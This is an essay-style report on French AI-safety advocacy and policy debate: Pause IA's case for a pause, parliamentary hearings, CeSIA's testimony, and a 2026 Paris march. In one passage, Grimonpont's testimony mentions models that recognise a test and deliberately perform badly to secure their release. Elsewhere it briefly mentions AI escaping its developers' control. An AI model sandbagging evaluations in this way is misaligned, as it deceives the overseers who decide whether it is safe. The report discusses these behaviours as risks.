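Dana's paper with Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, is a theoretical study of when training is guaranteed to work. They studied a network with a single hidden layer and *n* training examples that have little in common, as random examples described by very many numbers usually do. They proved that a number of neurons proportional to log *n* is enough for training to fit all the examples, with high probability. A thousandfold increase in the data therefore requires only a modest increase in the size of the network. Such a network is much simpler than a model like ChatGPT, and the result can't be used to make one safer today. The hope behind such work is that understanding why training finds one solution and not another will eventually help researchers predict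 what a large model has learned.

### Which risks come first

Many French academics work on the safety of AI systems without any link to EffiSciences, and most of them came to it through computer security or software verification. CEA-List's *Scientific report 2025* records that the institute's program PyRAT, which checks mathematically whether a neural network behaves as required, won an "AI Safety Challenge" held by the defence ministry's AI agency. In September 2025, researchers at Sorbonne University held the SCAI workshop *Adversarial Threats on Real Life Learning Systems*, on attacks against AI systems already in use.

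Security researchers usually start by assuming an attacker. Teddy Furon, who spoke in Lille in February 2026 as part of CRIStAL's *Machine Learning and Security* (2026), stressed the difference between robustness and security. A robust system copes with accidents such as a blurred photograph, whereas a secure one also withstands someone looking for its weakest point. Furon sorted the problems by the type of AI, how much access the attacker has, whether the weakness lies in the model or in how people misuse it, and whether the defender wants to repair, audit or deter. The case that worries Ségerie and David most, a model that pursues its own goals, does not fit easily into this scheme because no outside attacker is involved.

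Matteo Dora, of the AI-testing company Giskard, doubts that even the attackers are the main problem so far. In *Sécurité des agents IA* (May 2026), Dora told a French security association that there were many AI incidents but few attackers. Dora called this a Fermi paradox, after the physicist's question of why we see no aliens if they ought to be common. One of the sources was *RealHarm* (Le Jeune et al., 2025), which collects publicly reported failures of AI applications. Misinformation was the most common type of failure, and the companies involved usually suffered damage to their reputations. Such a collection is a good guide to what goes wrong now, but it cannot settle an argument like Ségerie's, which rests largely on systems that nobody has built yet.

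Malik Ghallab, a robotics and AI researcher in Toulouse, takes a position in between. In the 2026 LAAS-CNRS seminar *The Alignment Problem in AI*, Ghallab treated alignment as partly ordinary safety engineering and partly an open ethical problem. Machine learning and people's limited control over these systems make the engineering harder, and AI agents that act on their own make the ethical problem more urgent.

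Other academics question the premise. Students in a first-year course at Nice consider whether the step from narrow to general AI is "un acte de foi", an act of faith, and whose interests talk of general AI serves (slides on the I3S laboratory's site, 2025). AI progress since then has weakened the first doubt much more than the second. In *Aligning With Whom?*, a student essay at the business school ESSEC, de Trémiolles makes the related complaint that alignment work often reflects the priorities of a small group of researchers and institutions. The circle described here is indeed small, and much of its money comes from a few foreign donors.

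The disagreement also shows in what the universities fund. ENS hosts an institute on AI and society, which it co-founded with Université Paris-Dauphine and others. ENS's *The AI & Society Institute* lists the institute's priorities for 2025–2026 as governance and democracy, health and sustainability, and economic and social development. Catastrophic risk could fit under governance, but it is not a priority of its own, although Ségerie and his colleagues have taught the subject at ENS for four years.

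## Pause IA and the approach to policymakers, 2024–2026

While EffiSciences and its successors tried to win over students and professors, Pause IA raised the same fears in street protests and with politicians. makesense's *Pause IA*, the group's profile on a jobs site, describes its purpose as warning French citizens and public authorities about the grave dangers of the AI race and getting them to oppose it. The association's central demand is a pause in developing the most capable AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. People could keep using the AI products they already have.

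Pause IA belongs to PauseAI, an international network that campaigns for a treaty to pause AI development. PauseAI's *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)* offered €45,000 to €60,000 for a year leading the French campaign, about the cost of one and a half to two ML4Good camps. The director would report to PauseAI's international leadership but work inside a French association that already had its own board, volunteer teams and strategy.

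PauseAI planned to judge the director largely by how many active members they helped to recruit, whereas EffiSciences had preferred to concentrate on a few exceptional people. Each approach suits its purpose, since one good researcher can write an important paper, but a senator is unlikely to notice a campaign without many voters behind it. The director would also meet members of parliament, civil servants and regulators. This plan comes from a job advertisement, which doesn't show how many such meetings took place.

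### The case for a pause

Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause*, an undated essay probably written in 2024, answers people who share the group's fears but think a pause is impossible. Its technical argument is that training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments could track as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. Very few companies can make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only producer of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, in Taiwan, is the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips. The essay also calls Nvidia the only designer of the best chips, which is an overstatement because Google trains its models largely on chips of its own design, though Google also depends on TSMC.

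The harder problem is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris AI laboratory Kyutai, gave an example in April 2026 at a hearing held by Opecst, the office that advises both houses of the French parliament on science and technology. He explained that large, slow models can now train lighter and faster ones (Opecst, *Audition publique sur « Où va l’IA ? »*, 2026). If the computing power needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, a limit on large training runs will have to become stricter every few years. Eventually it would affect machines owned by universities and ordinary companies, which inspectors would find much harder to count.

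Pause IA also thought that a pause in the United States, or even in California alone, might be enough at first, because China and everyone else seemed to be well behind. The best Chinese models are now only months behind, so an American pause would gain much less time than it would have in 2024.

The essay's political argument relies on precedents. The Montreal Protocol banned the production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and their emissions have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. Treaties also ban biological and chemical weapons. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against human cloning, yet about 60 countries went on to ban it wholly or partly. Pause IA concludes that a series of national laws might be enough to stop a dangerous technology.

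These examples show that governments can agree to give up a technology, but most were easier cases than AI. Chemical companies had substitutes for the ozone-destroying gases, and hardly anyone wanted to clone people. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because they depend on scarce materials that inspectors can look for, and states want them badly.

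Pause IA replies that AI is in some ways easier to regulate than an industry such as petrochemicals, because a handful of laboratories with few employees develop the systems it worries about, and society does not yet depend on those systems. But the same laboratories sell products that many people already use. At the April hearing, a French official put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. Arthur Grimonpont, head of advocacy at CeSIA, said that the four largest American AI companies planned to invest $650 billion in infrastructure in 2026, and that technology companies had 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels, more than there are members of the European Parliament. The AI companies need future models to pay for this year's data centres, so they will presumably resist a pause as hard as any oil company would.

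The essay has little on how a pause would end. It warns that companies might gain influence over their regulators and get the pause lifted too early, but does not set out what evidence of safety would be enough to lift it. This matters for both signing and enforcing a treaty, because governments are more likely to accept a pause if they know what would end it.

The last argument is that when the stakes are this high, even a small chance of success justifies trying, at least for people who have no better strategy. Many in the French community would say they have one, such as working on European rules. Pause IA answers that the two strategies help each other, because a loud demand for a pause makes technical research and moderate regulation look reasonable. That is plausible, but the campaign could equally make the whole subject look extreme, and there is no good evidence from France for either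 effect.

### What the public wants

According to the essay, nearly 70% of the public supports a pause in AI development, and more than 60% favours a treaty banning artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Such figures depend heavily on the country and the wording of the question.

An OpinionWay poll for CeSIA in 2026 found less support, with 42% wanting to slow AI development sharply or pause it and 8% wanting to speed it up. The other half wanted something in between or had no opinion. The 42% may include people who want a sharp slowdown but oppose the complete halt that Pause IA demands.

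CeSIA, the sponsor, campaigns for stricter rules and so has an interest in the result, but a gap of five to one between the two ends of the scale is probably too large for its choice of question to explain. French politicians who want to go faster on AI do not seem to have public support. But they may not lose many votes over it, since people can dislike the pace of AI and still vote on pensions or the cost of living.

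### Parliament in 2024

In March 2024 the government's Artificial Intelligence Commission set out its recommendations for French policy. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, the president of ENS, co-chaired the commission. Pause IA responded with a counter-report backed by 14 experts and five organisations.

The counter-report does not seem to have led parliament to consult its authors on AI. In November 2024 Opecst published its own long study of the subject, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), by a deputy and two senators. The study's list of people heard includes the Commission's two co-chairs and two general rapporteurs, but not Pause IA, CeSIA or EffiSciences. The only person on it from the circle around EffiSciences is Siméon Campos, listed for SaferAI among the companies and associations, along with Mistral AI, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

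CeSIA was absent because it started only in March 2024, when the hearings were already under way. The three politicians had other chances to hear about severe risks when they met staff of the British AI Safety Institute in London, and of OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. They heard about safety mainly from governments and companies, and hardly at all from campaigners.

Their study sorts opinion about general AI into three camps. "Techno-pessimists" see a threat to human existence, moderate pessimists see dangers that preventive measures can address, and techno-optimists see no threat to human existence. The study places the idea of a moratorium in the first camp, alongside transhumanism, the project of enhancing people with technology.

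When the three presented the study, Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who chairs Opecst, asked whether a moratorium made sense when children were already using generative AI. Corinne Narassiguin, one of the two senators who wrote the study, called the idea "totalement illusoire" (totally illusory). She said no one could ban AI because any company in the world could invest in it. She also accused Elon Musk, the best-known supporter of a moratorium, of calling for one while investing heavily to catch up with his competitors.

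Pause IA has good replies to most of this. A halt to new and more powerful systems would not affect the products that children use. Almost any company can build an AI application, but very few can afford to train a leading model. Musk's motives may well have been bad, but they have no bearing on whether the systems are dangerous. Narassiguin's stronger objection was that American and Chinese interests conflicted, so no binding international rules would emerge soon.

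The deputy Alexandre Sabatou offered another reason for calm, citing the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that generative AI was approaching a ceiling. He acknowledged that better methods might get past it. No ceiling appeared, and when Sabatou asked experts about this at the April 2026 hearing, Pérez answered that in some subjects language models had gone from primary-school to university level within a year.

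### From the Paris summit to the 2026 hearing

Patrick Chaize, the other senator, had hoped to use the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 to make progress on global governance. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration of principles, even though it was non-binding. Advocates of a treaty then had to explain why such governments would accept inspections.

CeSIA made a narrower demand, helping to launch a worldwide appeal for "red lines", or bans on particular uses and capabilities of AI that carry unacceptable risks. Grimonpont told Opecst that twelve Nobel laureates had signed the appeal and that it had been presented to the United Nations in September 2025. Red lines are easier for a government to accept than a pause, because it can support them and still want its companies to build better models. They may be harder to enforce, though, because developers often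 discover what a model can do only after training it.

In April 2026 Grimonpont was the first person from CeSIA to appear in one of these two Opecst inquiries. He started with social networks' recommendation algorithms, which he called simple AI systems that had already damaged public debate because they pursued the wrong objective. He then described four larger risks: manipulation of information, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that behave in ways their developers do not control. As an example of the last, he mentioned models that recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it if they expect a high score to prevent their release.

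He asked that France and the EU enforce their existing laws, fund large AI projects only if these produce safe systems, and encourage talks on a binding international agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is close to what Pause IA wants, except that the agreement would ban dangerous uses and capabilities rather than stop the development of leading models altogether.

The nuclear model may be awkward in France. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries, including France, keep their nuclear weapons while the others promised not to acquire any. A similar deal on AI could leave the United States and China with the strongest systems and require France to go without. Opecst's members would probably dislike that, since much of the discussion at both sessions was about sovereignty and dependence on American companies.

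This worry could be turned into an argument for a pause, because a pause would bind the American leaders in AI first and a country that is behind has less to lose from it. Grimonpont came close to this argument when he said that Europe could not and should not compete on computing power, and should set the world's standards instead. Pause IA's essay does not make this argument, which seems a missed opportunity with French politicians.

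The response was polite. Narassiguin, who in 2024 had thought other risks more urgent than existential ones, said that existential risks were still very present and that people had somewhat set them aside. She may not have changed her mind, since she was summing up the discussion and her next question was about sovereignty. Piednoir closed by saying he was convinced that nobody could stop AI. He supported safeguards for personal data and copyright but thought that going further would be unrealistic.

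He also recalled a video about an AI system that turns everything into paper clips. Someone had mentioned it in November 2024, more than a year before CeSIA spoke to the office, and it had made a strong impression on the members. Grimonpont told him that CeSIA had co-produced it. Raja Chatila, a roboticist who advises Opecst, objected that the video showed only what a stupid AI could do, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature.

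### Access and influence

Campos got a meeting and Grimonpont got a hearing, but neither can point to a French law or official recommendation that changed as a result. Opecst informs parliament and does not write laws, so its effect would have been limited even if its members had been persuaded. Daniel Andler, a philosopher on its scientific council, said at the end of the April session that such hearings suffer from selection bias, because everyone who takes part supports the development of AI. Inviting Pause IA would have been one way to correct for that.

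The community has probably come closest to influencing policy in Brussels, through CeSIA's work on the EU's code of practice and on manipulation risks. An official evaluator helps to decide how a regulator understands a danger, and most witnesses at a hearing have less influence than that. It is still hard to say what wording in the code, if any, CeSIA changed.

Technical standards may offer another route. Sabatou and his colleagues wanted France to put more effort into the committees that write them, and objected to Europe relying on experts from American and Chinese companies. Campos, a safety researcher, works on such standards, so he and Sabatou, a politician worried about sovereignty, want much the same thing here. Governments won't need the GPAI Policy Lab's research on verifying commitments until they start to negotiate, but a treaty on AI would be almost useless without verification.

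### The march of 14 November 2026

Pause IA's most visible action in 2026 was a march through Paris, organised with another campaign group, Stop The AI Race. The organisers chose the date because Donald Trump was due in China on 18 November for a summit of Pacific countries, where he would meet Xi Jinping. They wanted the two presidents to agree to end the AI arms race. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, reported that they were calling for an international treaty.

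The route reflected the same point. According to *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, a notice in the activist calendar L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, marchers would gather near the American embassy at 11 am, walk along the Seine to a second rally near the Chinese embassy at noon, and finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Other groups planned marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington on the same day.

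The campaign aimed at both presidents, dropping the essay's idea that America could start alone. This makes sense in a world where China has nearly caught up, but it leaves French marchers asking for something no French politician can deliver. Emmanuel Macron's government could at most have promised to argue abroad for a treaty.

The march also had a lot of competition. The day before, Linternaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026) reported that the authorities expected 30,000 to 60,000 demonstrators in Paris on the day of the march. It named three main protests, about police use of firearms, violence against children and the cost of living, and mentioned the AI march only further down. Neither the police nor the press seems to have published a turnout figure for the AI march. It is therefore hard to tell whether it succeeded, since a few hundred people would be a respectable crowd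 for a new cause and several thousand would be a breakthrough.

### Hiatus and the dispute over priorities

Many French activists oppose AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. The Hiatus coalition, which appeared in February 2025 around the Paris summit, objects to the spread of AI on social, democratic and ecological grounds. It opposes AI in general, including software that helps decide who gets a public service.

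Some French critics go further and say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Narassiguin made a mild version of this argument in 2024. The argument has some force, because ministers and journalists can follow only a few AI stories at once, and a regulator who spends the year on hypothetical pandemics has less time to address discrimination.

Part of Grimonpont's testimony can be read as a reply to Hiatus, although he was not responding to it. He began with social networks and first asked for stricter enforcement of existing law. He complained that the EU had imposed only one fine under its Digital Services Act, €120 million on the platform X, and that regulators could have quickly punished the makers of the chatbot Grok for the mass production of fake sexual images, including images of children. Someone who cared only about present harms could have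 asked for the same. Pause IA advises its supporters to listen to other people's worries and explain how a pause would help with them, and it expects mass unemployment to bring in new allies.

The two movements already reach some of the same people. The activist calendar listed the November march under ecology and under surveillance and civil liberties, which are Hiatus's subjects more than Pause IA's. But a pause on the most capable models would not affect facial recognition or the water that existing data centres use, nor would banning facial recognition stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control. Limits on new data centres are perhaps the one measure both could campaign for, because they would save electricity and water and restrict the computing power available for training.
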